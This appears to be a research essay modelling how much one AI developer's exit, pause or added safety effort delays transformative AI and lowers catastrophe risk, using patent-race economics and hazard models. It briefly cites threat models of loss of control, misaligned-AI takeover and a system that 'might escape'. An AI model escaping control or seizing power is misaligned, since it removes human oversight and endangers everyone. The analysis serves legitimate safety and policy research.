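Economists developed this model to study patent races, in which firms compete to be the first to make an invention. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each pay for research at the start, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. A firm that spends more has a higher rate, meaning a higher constant chance of finishing per unit of time. The expected time until the invention is one over the sum of the firms' rates, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of that sum. Both results apply directly to first arrival among AI developers.

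In Loury's model, firms choose how much to spend, and each spends less as the number of firms grows, though the invention still comes sooner on average. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reply with the same main title, kept the exponentially distributed dates but had firms pay most of their costs as they go, until one succeeds. In their model, each firm spends more when it has more rivals. So if a firm drops out, the others speed up in Loury's model and slow down in Lee and Wilde's. The tables above hold rivals' rates constant, so their results fall between the two.

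Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, found conditions under which the total amount of research does not depend on how many firms there are. In their model, each firm can run several projects aimed at the same invention, and firms selling the same product compete on price. Their result is one reason to hold first arrival fixed when comparing fields with different numbers of developers. Taken as a prediction about an exit, it implies that persuading one developer to leave would gain no time, because the remaining firms would do as much research in total as before. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the ‘Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms’*, disputed that the result holds in a wide range of situations.

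Economists who now study AI have inherited these choices. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a model of AI competition that extends the literature on research races, which they trace to Loury and to Lee and Wilde. In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own computing power, as in the table that gives each developer a ten-year mean. Gan contrasts this with a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the developers share a fixed pool of resources.

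According to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025), models of patent races often assume an exponential distribution. It became standard partly because it is convenient. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, gave another reason: it suits someone who has almost no idea how much knowledge the invention will take, so that each further bit of knowledge is as likely as any other to complete it. This fairly describes waiting for a simple idea that everyone has overlooked, like ReLU. But in Reinganum's model the chance of success is constant per unit of knowledge, and firms gather knowledge faster as time goes on, so their chance of success per year rises. She also assumed that firms keep their findings private, which AI developers have only partly done.

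The most serious objection to the model is that past work has no effect on a developer's current chance of discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues raised this objection to the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, noting that it means no firm can pull ahead. In the paper's alternative model, a firm's chance rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm that starts earlier then stays the favourite as long as it keeps working, though a later one can still finish first by luck.

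AI developers clearly build on their earlier work, and one that has just trained the best model in the world is closer to transformative AI than it was five years before. If two equal developers each have a yearly chance of reaching it that rises with experience, the second tends to follow the first sooner than the ten years in the table, because it has been getting closer too. An exit by either one therefore postpones first arrival by less than five years.

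## How the assumed distribution of arrival dates changes the answer

When developers build on their earlier work, their chances of success rise over time and an exit gains less than in the exponential model. How much less depends on how steeply the chances rise. If the chances fall over time, an exit gains more than in the exponential model. Dropping the assumption of independent arrival dates can change the result even more than changing the shape of the distribution.

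### The gap between the first two arrivals

One result holds for any arrival dates, independent or not. An exit moves first arrival only if the departing developer would have been first, and it then moves it to the runner-up's date. So if a persuader picks one of $n$ developers at random and gets it to exit, expected first arrival moves later by

$$\frac{1}{n}\,E[\text{second arrival} - \text{first arrival}].$$

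Uncertainty about the dates makes an exit more valuable only if it widens this gap.

### Rising and falling chances

The Weibull distribution extends the exponential by letting the chance of success change over time. A developer's probability of not having arrived by time $t$ is

$$P(T > t) = e^{-(t/\theta)^k},$$

where $\theta$ sets the scale and $k$ is called the shape. When $k = 1$, the chance per year is constant and the distribution is exponential. When $k$ is above 1, the chance rises, which suits a developer that builds on its own earlier work. When $k$ is below 1, the chance falls. That suits a developer that may be on the wrong track, so that each year without success is a reason to expect more such years.

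If $n$ independent developers have the same $\theta$ and $k$, the probability that none has arrived by time $t$ is $e^{-n(t/\theta)^k}$. This is another Weibull distribution with the same shape, and its mean is proportional to $n^{-1/k}$. An exit therefore multiplies the expected wait for first arrival by

$$\left(\frac{n}{n-1}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The table shows how much the expected wait increases when one developer exits. The third column shows how long each distribution's right tail is, by giving the time that a developer with a median wait of ten years has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

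| Shape $k$ | Chance per year | One-in-ten late date | 2 developers | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 110 years | 300% | 125% | 56% | 23% |
| 1 | Constant | 33 years | 100% | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | Rises | 15 years | 26% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

Suppose expected first arrival is three years away. With two developers, an exit adds nine years in the top row, three in the middle row and about nine months in the bottom row. With ten developers, it adds about eight months, four months and just over one month.

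These percentages apply to the wait measured from when the developers start. If they have already worked for a long time without success, the percentage increase in the remaining wait moves towards the figure in the middle row, because the chance of success per year changes little over a short remaining period. In the bottom row, the remaining wait is then short, so even a large percentage increase may add only a few months.

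The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, gives a similar picture. Its log-spread $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a median of ten years and a log-spread of 1, a developer has about a two-in-three chance of arriving between 3.7 and 27 years from now. With a log-spread of 0.25, that range shrinks to between 7.8 and 12.8 years. When one of two independent developers exits, the expected wait is multiplied by

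$$\frac{1}{2\,\Phi(-\sigma/\sqrt{2})},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The increase is 109% with a log-spread of 1 and 16% with a log-spread of 0.25.

### Why the right tail matters for few developers and the early tail for many

The LessWrong reader who defended persuading a single organisation relied on both a long right tail in the distribution of arrival dates and a small number of developers. The mathematics supports combining these conditions, because after one developer exits, the first arrival is very late only if every remaining developer is very late. Suppose each developer has a one-in-ten chance of still not having arrived by 2050, and the dates are independent. The chance that nobody has arrived by 2050 is then one in ten if one of two developers exits, one in a hundred if one of three exits, and one in a billion if one of ten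 exits.

The tail of the distribution contributes less to the gain from an exit as the number of developers grows. Suppose the exponential model with a mean of ten years is changed so that any developer that has not arrived after ten years arrives then. With two developers, this cut-off reduces the gain from five years to two. With three, it reduces the gain from 1.7 years to 1.2. With ten, it reduces a gain of about six weeks by less than an hour.

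With many developers, the early part of the distribution matters instead. If ten developers have independent arrival dates with the same distribution, the first arrives on average at the 9th percentile of that distribution and the second at the 18th. With two developers, these are the 33rd and 67th percentiles. An exit by one of ten is therefore worth most when a developer might arrive far ahead of the others through luck or an unusual idea. If all ten might take fifty years but are all likely to need at least eight, persuading only one of them to exit achieves little.

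### Causes that all developers share

Independence is a more doubtful assumption than any particular shape, because a chip shortage or a missing idea can hold up every developer at once. To separate such causes from a developer's own problems, write each arrival date as a shared part $S$ plus a private part $P_i$:

$$T_i = S + P_i$$

First arrival is then $S + \min(P_1, \dots, P_n)$. A delay by one developer can change only the second term, so the shared part $S$ cancels when we compare first arrival with and without the delay. Uncertainty about $S$, such as whether the field will succeed in 2028 or in 2060, therefore adds nothing to the months gained by persuading one developer to delay.

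Suppose nobody knows $S$, but everybody knows that Alder will arrive first, Birch two months later, and Cedar seven months after Alder. If Alder alone delays by a year, first arrival comes two months later, because Birch then gets there first. If Birch alone delays, the date of first arrival doesn't change. If both delay by a year, first arrival comes seven months later, on Cedar's date. Persuading Birch to delay therefore adds five months if Alder also delays, and nothing otherwise. Permanent exits would postpone first arrival no further than these one-year delays.

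If one of the three developers, chosen at random, dropped out, the first success would come 20 days later on average. If the three dates were instead independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of ten years, the average delay would be 20 months, thirty times as long. We could be equally uncertain in both cases about when the field will succeed.

Most real situations would lie between these extremes. Suppose two developers have the same expected arrival date, each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, and shared causes account for some proportion of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The next table shows the gains if one of the two, chosen at random, exits.

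| Variance from shared causes | Expected gap between the two | An exit adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 21 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 6.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 99.9% | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |

The time gained from an exit shrinks only with the square root of the share of variance in arrival dates that is specific to each developer. The argument therefore doesn't need arrival dates to be largely independent, since an exit still gains almost a year when 90% of the variance is shared. But recent leads are shorter than that. For this model to produce an expected gap of 3.4 months, which was Google's lag behind GPT-5, shared causes would have to account for more than 99.7% of the variance.

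A shared cause can also lengthen the gaps between developers, so it doesn't simply cancel out. If a chip shortage halved everyone's pace, a five-point lead on Epoch AI's index would equal more than eight months instead of about four. Leads might therefore be longer when the whole field is slow. If everything takes twice as long, a developer's exit adds twice as many months to the wait, although the percentage increase stays the same.

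This affects the top row of the Weibull table. One natural reason the chance of success might fall over time is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and failure suggests that it is hard. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which someone's estimate of the yearly chance of building AGI falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 after a hundred years of failure. But every developer faces the same problem. If two developers have the same unknown constant rate, the exit of one doubles the expected wait whatever the rate is. That is a 100% increase, compared with 300% in the top row. A 300% increase would require the two developers to take separate approaches, each of which could fail for reasons that don't affect the other.

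### What timeline forecasts say about one developer

Published forecasts of AI timelines have the long right tails that the argument calls for, but they generally concern first arrival.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most explicit distributions of arrival dates. Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only how much work had gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of $1/(N+2)$ that something will happen on the next trial after $N$ trials without it. In 1956 that rule would have given even odds of AGI in the first year. Davidson considered this absurd and chose a much lower starting chance, about 1 in 300, by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies.

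Davidson also tried defining a trial as a calendar year, as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. Combining the three definitions, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible inputs giving 1% to 18%. According to Epoch AI, his distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and does not reach 50% until after 2100.

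The forecast has a very long right tail, but all three definitions count trials for the field as a whole. It would be the same if one organisation did all the research or if fifty shared it, so it can't tell us how far apart the first and second developers would be. By design, it also leaves out evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI.

Forecasts that use this evidence now give earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system counts as an automated coder when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again and defined the milestone by what "the leading AI company" would do. The forecast therefore gives a date only for the front-runner,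 and the runner-up could be a month or several years behind.

Part of the right tail in these forecasts comes from causes that affect all developers. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty spreads over more years at late dates partly because it projects slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years. Slower growth might lengthen the gaps between developers, but it gives little reason to expect one developer to succeed years before another.

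The same forecast of the first arrival can therefore imply very different dates for a single developer. In the earlier example of ten equal, independent developers with the first arrival expected in three years, each developer's mean arrival time was 30 years, and one developer's exit delayed the expected first arrival by four months. If the other nine instead followed within a year of the first, each developer's mean would be less than four years, and an exit would probably delay the first arrival by only days. Someone who treats a published forecast of the first arrival as the date for a particular company will expect that company to arrive months to decades too soon.

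Which developer arrives first may also depend on the date of first arrival. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it comes by the end of 2027, Forethought expects that a current US front-runner will very likely develop transformative AI. If it comes by 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken the front-runners, and if it comes by 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. So although the shared part cancels in the formula, an early date still makes today's leaders more likely to be first. Persuading one of them to delay is therefore more likely to affect first arrival if timelines are short.

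### Shared methods and computing power

The forecasts don't give the private part, so we have to estimate it from other evidence, most directly from the models released so far. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to explain each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by its training compute, release period and developer. The release period stands for methods that spread across the field, and the developer for techniques that a company keeps to itself. The remainder is particular to the model.

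Methods that spread across the field cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Differences between developers accounted for 14 to 18% of the variation in scores. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. By these estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got about 10, 9 and 6 times as much from their computing power as small developers did, so the three companies that have led since 2023 were within a factor of two of one another. But the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so uncertain that the true differences could be much larger.

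The results suggest that a developer at the frontier does not stay ahead for long on private techniques alone. We can't tell from them how much of a developer's arrival date depends on factors common to all developers, because computing power is partly shared and partly private. Better chips help every developer, but each has to raise its own money and compete for its own supply. A rival with half the leader's computing power is limited by its own budget, so it could arrive much later even if it knows every method the leader knows.

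The data also have weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues measured frontier progress starting from Meta's Llama 2, although GPT-4 was already out and more capable, so they probably overstate how much computing power at the frontier grew. Their figures for large closed models come from one website's estimates. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and now dominate the frontier. Grok 4 apparently used far more computing power than GPT-5 but didn't match it, which suggests that developers' private techniques still matter among these newer models.

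Individual training runs also vary in efficiency. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their computing power as those at the 10th. Some of this reflects specialisation, but some may be luck, which affects only the developer doing the training run and so could put either of two equal developers ahead.

### Discoveries made many times and discoveries missed for decades

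Known methods may be enough to reach transformative AI. If they aren't, the time between the first and second developers reaching it depends on how soon the second finds whatever the first one found.

Historians have collected many cases in which people made the same discovery independently. Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that these "multiples" suggest a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. On that view, the date of a discovery depends mostly on the state of the field, and removing one developer changes it little.

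Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on 12,564 highly cited papers that later researchers tended to cite instead of the earlier work those papers built on. They counted how many of these papers had displaced the same earlier paper. If discoveries were independent events, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which large clusters are very rare. Large clusters were much more common than that in these papers and in three other collections, including Merton's own list, as one would expect if shared causes drive discoveries.

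Counts of simultaneous discoveries need some care, though. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports a manual check of 80 papers, which classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications. The other 34 were independent discoveries.

Multiples also need not come close together. Merton, quoted on this point in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, counted discoveries that were far apart in calendar time, as long as the state of knowledge was similar. *What's in a name?*, about a concept in biochemistry that later researchers rediscovered, argues that the "in the air" explanation does not account for rediscoveries years or decades after the original. Those years are what a persuader is trying to gain, so an exit would be extremely valuable even if a second discovery were certain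 to follow fifteen years later.

Merton acknowledged a limit to the inevitability of discoveries. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many it takes to make success likely within a given time. If fewer people try, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" during that time. A developer's exit reduces the number trying, which might make a large difference in a field of three but may make none in a crowded field.

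In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed studies that tried to measure the rate and found it was about 2 to 3% for an ordinary scientific paper. The best data come from structural biology, where scientists deposit their protein structures in a confidential archive before publishing. Separate teams had worked on closely related structures in 2.9% of cases. Clancy calculated that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea stays at 2 to 3% a year, it is more likely than not that nobody will do so within twenty years.

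Important ideas attract more people. In the protein archive, the most popular group of related structures drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy considered a hypothetical 10% chance each year that somebody else would make an important discovery. The chance of nobody else making it in twenty years would fall to 12%. The average wait would still be ten years, which would be a very long lead for an AI developer.

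Long gaps are also harder to observe than short ones. Once someone publishes a discovery, others learn of it and stop looking, so nobody finds out how long they would have taken. The developers that caught up with GPT-5, for instance, may have learned from it. The Cold War is a partial exception, because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for decades. Clancy says that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. Soviet mathematicians had meanwhile worked extensively on similar problems.

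From this evidence, Clancy concludes that ideas people can see will be important probably have several potential discoverers. Fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Everyone in the field already knows that transformative AI would be important, so many people are trying to build it. But a missing ingredient might be fragile. ReLU, for example, is so simple that it is unlikely to have looked like the way to train much deeper networks.

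The history of AI is also evidence against long gaps between developers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), the learning architectures that came to dominate machine learning in the 2010s emerged from several labs at nearly the same time, after a long period of dormancy. If so, the long wait for missing ideas delayed the shared part of the arrival date without spreading out the parts private to each lab. This history therefore supports a long right tail for the first arrival much better than it supports a long lead for the first developer.

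### Secrecy and automated research

When a developer keeps an idea secret, the idea affects that developer's arrival date but not the others'. Mertens and colleagues infer from the differences between developers that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. How much more slowly is unclear, because they estimated the size of these differences but did not observe the techniques or how long each stayed secret.

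AI systems that do AI research might widen the leads further. Forethought expects that if this research is automated by 2027, software improvements will probably drive very rapid progress, which raises the risk that one company or government gains a decisive advantage. But a lead in capability can widen while the lead in time stays the same. Suppose Alder automates its research in January 2032 and Birch in April, and each then needs six months to reach transformative AI, so Alder arrives in July and Birch in October. By June, Alder's systems may be far more capable than Birch's, but Birch is still only three months behind. If Alder exited in January, the first arrival would be delayed by three months.

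The lead in time grows only if automation helps Alder in a way that Birch can't repeat on the same schedule. Alder's AI researchers might find an idea that Birch's don't, or Alder might buy up chips that Birch would have used. The lead could also shrink if Birch learns from Alder's results.

If developers can reach transformative AI by known methods, the first two arrivals therefore seem likely to be months apart. A gap of years would probably require a private discovery or a large difference in resources, but even a small chance of one can account for most of the average gap. Suppose Alder is certain to be first, with a 90% chance of leading by three months and a 10% chance of leading by five years. Its exit would then postpone the expected first arrival by 8.7 months, six of which come from the five-year case. A six-month delay would postpone it by only 3.3 months, and a one-year delay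 by only 3.9. If the chance of a five-year lead were 1% instead, the exit would postpone it by 3.6 months, only slightly more than a six-month delay would.

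## What extra months do to the risk

Delaying the first arrival of more advanced AI is safer only if people use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. Meanwhile, existing AI systems keep running, and some may be dangerous. A month of delay can therefore lower or raise the risk of catastrophe.

### Learning and exposure

Gan models the takeoff, his term for the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists, and combines both effects in one calculation. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI.

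The model measures danger as a hazard, which is roughly the chance that the catastrophe happens this month, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month gives a total hazard of 0.12 over a year. A total hazard of $H$ gives a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-H}$, which is about 11% for a total of 0.12 and 75% for a total of 1.39.

The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up for as long as the model stays in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge, $S$, shrinks both. If $F$ is capability and $\dot F$ is the speed at which it rises, the hazard is

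$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S},$$

where $h$ is the state hazard and $k$ is the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any safety knowledge. If developers slow down, they take the same steps with more knowledge, but they also spend more months with each model.

Gan's "value of a month" is the total hazard avoided per month of delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works it out for a short pause after which development continues at the pace it would have had anyway:

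$$v = mA - w$$

Here $m$ is the rate at which safety research removes later hazard, $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard from the models that already exist. At the start of the takeoff, $m = 0.086$ in the scenario, so each month of research removes 8.3% of later hazard. With $A = 1.386$ and $w = 0.00235$, a month's pause is worth 0.117. A year's pause is worth about 7.5 times that, rather than 12, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next to remove. The year's pause cuts the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, and the risk from 75% to 40%.

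If nobody learns anything during the pause, $m$ is zero and the value of a month is $-w$, because the hazard ahead is as large as before and people have spent another month exposed to the existing models. But at the start of the takeoff, the existing models are so much less dangerous than the later ones that a fiftieth of the assumed learning rate would be enough to break even.

Slowing down has a similar effect to pausing. In Gan's model, if every developer halved the share of computing power it gives to research, arrival would move only from 18 months to 22.1, but the risk would fall from 75% to about 66%. At full speed, one more month of delay lowers the hazard by about 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through extra exposure.

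A pause without learning is normally harmful, but it can help if computing power grows in the meantime, because the developer resumes with more chips and gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, and it postpones arrival by only 5.2 months. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8. The benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If haste makes each step more dangerous than that, catching up could cancel the gain.

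### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 75% and 40% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and both are judgments, not estimates from data. The 40% was the project's guess at the risk if outside assessors estimated the danger from each company and the government capped it. Although that policy is not a pause, Gan treats it as a 12-month pause during which computing power stays constant, then chooses the learning rate that gives a risk of 40%.

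The model takes as an input the judgment that a year's pause nearly halves the risk, so it is not evidence for that judgment. It is useful for working out what else would have to be true if that judgment were right. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

Other people estimate much lower risks. Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk at full speed, the probability that Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The value of a month at full speed then falls from 0.083 to 0.017. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, which would lower the value of a month further.

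### What waiting costs

Even if delay lowers the risk from AI, it postpones the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the two only for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising that average to about 1,400 years. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

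The choice is usually between launching now and launching later. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability $p_0$, and safety work reduces that probability at a continuous rate $r$ per year. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after it (1/1,400). Life expectancy is then highest with a delay of

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

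years, or with no delay if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies the formula to three starting risks.

| Remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | 5% risk today | 25% risk today | 75% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 7.9 years |
| 10% | No delay | 2.8 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 17 months | 22 months |

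Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate or slow pace. If progress is fast, the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only slightly, and about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

Bostrom tries several refinements, none of which changes the general pattern. Discounting future years by 3% a year makes the best delay longer, as does giving less weight to each extra year of an already long life. Expecting life to be much better after superintelligence makes the best delay shorter.

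The size of the benefit matters more. If success raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the best delay with a 25% risk and 10% yearly progress would be about 13 years instead of 2.8. The formula also overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations has a reason to wait much longer. Bostrom notes that, in theory, even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk of extinction.

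So the losses from waiting are a serious objection to delays of decades, and to any delay for someone who thinks the risk is small. But if the risk is around 25% and safety work makes reasonable progress, they are only a weak reason to reject a delay of months or a few years, which is what one developer's restraint might gain.

### Time now and time near the end

The timing of extra months may matter as much as their number. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it as an assistant, instead of guessing from weaker predecessors. In his more detailed model, safety progress is very fast for the first few weeks or months after that point, still fast for about another year, and slower afterward. The best plan is then often to pause for a few months to a few years once the system is ready, and in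 some cases to hurry to reach that point. But Bostrom chose these rates of progress himself, and the conclusion follows almost directly from them.

There are other reasons to save a pause for the end. By then it should be clearer which kinds of system are dangerous, and so what to test and regulate. Governments and researchers may be more worried and more willing to act together. A developer could also spend the pause making a particular system safe, whereas methods it develops today may not work on systems built differently.

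A pause now could reduce the time available near the end. A careful developer that stops today may lose its lead, and with it the ability to slow things down by pausing later. Because chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, the most dangerous stretch could also be shorter, even though first arrival would come later. In Gan's exception, that shorter stretch is a benefit because people spend fewer months with dangerous models, but it is a loss if those months are also the best ones for safety research.

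A leading developer that stopped today would, however, make a striking political statement. People ask why a company that warns about AI keeps building it, and its warnings would be more convincing if it gave up its position. The pressure to continue will probably also be strongest late in AI development, when the technology is most valuable, so a developer that plans to pause later may never do it. Bostrom, by contrast, worries that if people see an early pause achieve nothing, they will be less willing to pause when it would help.

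In Gan's main scenario, a month's pause is most valuable at the start of the takeoff, and its value turns negative about two months before the end. By then the existing model is already dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. These results are compatible with the case for waiting, because Gan's takeoff starts only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which Kokotajlo's forecast put in mid-2028. For someone deciding today, even a pause at the start of that takeoff would be a late one.

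The main disagreement is about the last few months, and it depends on how dangerous it is to keep a very capable system while studying it. Gan counts that danger as state hazard. Bostrom's main model leaves it out, so the harms of a pause are mostly ordinary deaths and postponed benefits, although he also tries a version in which the world becomes more dangerous and the death rate doubles. A pause just before deployment is attractive if the developer can keep the system secure, but the pause should come earlier if the system might escape.

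Gan also tested what happens if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. When its productivity triples over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Starting then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for starting at the beginning, which is a modest gain. Neither change has much effect on its own. The case for a late pause would be stronger if the danger continued after the takeoff, because knowledge gained late would protect people in that period too.

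It seems better to ask a single developer to promise to pause once its AI can do most of its own research than to ask it to pause today, unless pausing today would lead others to pause too or the developer is about to lose its lead anyway. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead for extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are now so short that the promise would gain a few months at most, and nothing if the developer had fallen behind by then.

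### Two months and eighteen months

In the earlier examples, an exit postponed first arrival by two months when Birch was certain to be that far behind Alder, and by 18 months on average when one of three equal developers left with first arrival three years away. Gan's formula for a pause can turn these figures into changes in risk:

$$\Delta H = -\frac{1 - e^{-m\delta}}{m}\,(mA - w),$$

where $\delta$ is the postponement in months. The inputs are illustrative:

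- Without a postponement, the risk of catastrophe is 25%, so $A = 0.288$.
- Existing systems add a hazard of 0.001 for each month of waiting, or about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.
- Each month of safety work removes either 1% of the hazard still ahead ($m = 0.0101$) or 8% ($m = 0.0834$), which is close to Gan's rate.
- The new knowledge reaches whichever developer arrives first and keeps its full value. Development then continues along the same path as before, only later.

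The table gives the risk of catastrophe that remains.

| Hazard removed by a month of safety work | No postponement | Two months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 24.7% | 22.6% |
| 8% | 25% | 21.8% | 7.1% |

Two months of fast learning lower the risk more than 18 months of slow learning. Even the smallest of these reductions could be worth the wait. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a reduction of 0.3 percentage points would save more than 20 million lives on average. By comparison, about 10 million people die of ordinary causes in two months.

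The results also depend on how dangerous the existing systems are. If those systems added a hazard of 0.005 a month instead of 0.001, slow learning would no longer offset the exposure, and the risk would rise to 25.3% with a two-month delay and 27.6% with an 18-month delay. With fast learning, the risk would still fall, to 22.3% and 10.5% respectively.

An average delay of 18 months also lowers the risk less than a certain delay of 18 months. In the example of three equal developers, the one that exits had a one-in-three chance of being first, with an expected lead of 54 months in that case. With fast learning and the original hazard of 0.001, a certain 18-month delay lowers the risk by 17.9 percentage points. A one-in-three chance of a 54-month delay lowers it by 7.8 points on average, because most of the learning happens in the first two years. With slow learning the difference is small: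 2.4 points for the certain delay and 2.1 for the one-in-three chance.

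## What more safety effort at one developer is worth

Safety effort can lower the risk of catastrophe without changing any developer's timeline. How far the total risk falls depends on how the developers' separate risks combine.

### Three ways the risks can combine

Suppose developer $i$'s system has a chance $r_i$ of being unsafe, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Let $s_i$ be the developer's chance of arriving first. We can combine these chances into a total risk in three simple ways.

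| Case | What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| First-system | Only the first system to arrive matters | $\sum_i s_i r_i$ |
| Every-system | Any unsafe system causes a catastrophe | $1 - \prod_i (1 - r_i)$ |
| Protector | One safe system protects everyone from the unsafe ones | $\prod_i r_i$ |

The every-system and protector formulas assume that the developers' risks are independent. Suppose all developers are equally likely to be first and each has a 20% risk, and Alder then cuts its risk to 10%. The next table shows how many percentage points this takes off the total risk.

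| Developers | First-system | Every-system | Protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | almost 0 |

Each figure is ten points multiplied by the chance that the outcome depends on Alder's system. In the first-system case, this is the chance that Alder arrives first. In the every-system case, it is the chance that all the other systems are safe, because otherwise a catastrophe happens whatever Alder does. In the protector case, it is the chance that all the others are unsafe. All three chances shrink as the number of developers grows.

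A small drop in total risk can be a large or small share of that risk. With three developers in the protector case, Alder's extra safety effort halves the total risk, from 0.8% to 0.4%. With ten developers in the every-system case, it lowers the total from 89% to 88%.

The figures also depend on how risky the rivals are. If every developer had an 80% risk and Alder cut its own to 70%, the figures in the every-system and protector columns would be swapped. With three developers, Alder's work would then reduce the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points in the every-system case and 6.4 in the protector case.

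A developer's exit affects total risk quite differently from extra safety effort. Suppose one of three equal developers, each with a 20% risk, stops for good. Ignoring any benefit from the extra time, the total risk stays the same in the first-system case. It falls by 12.8 percentage points in the every-system case, twice as much as if the developer had halved its own risk. In the protector case, it rises by 3.2 percentage points because there is one fewer possible protector.

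The assumption that developers fail independently is as doubtful here as the same assumption was for arrival dates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that making AI safe is too hard for the usual level of effort, and a 10% chance that it is too hard even for Alder's extra effort. The rivals then all succeed or all fail together. In the every-system case, Alder's extra effort doesn't reduce the risk, because the rivals' systems are unsafe whenever it would have helped. In the protector case, it lowers the risk by the full ten percentage points, however many developers there are. Real risks are presumably partly shared, since developers use similar methods, and partly specific to one developer, such as the risk from a company's decision to skip a test.

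The tables also keep each developer's risk the same as the number of developers grows, which may understate the risk when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model Gan summarises, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed.

### What would have to be true for each case

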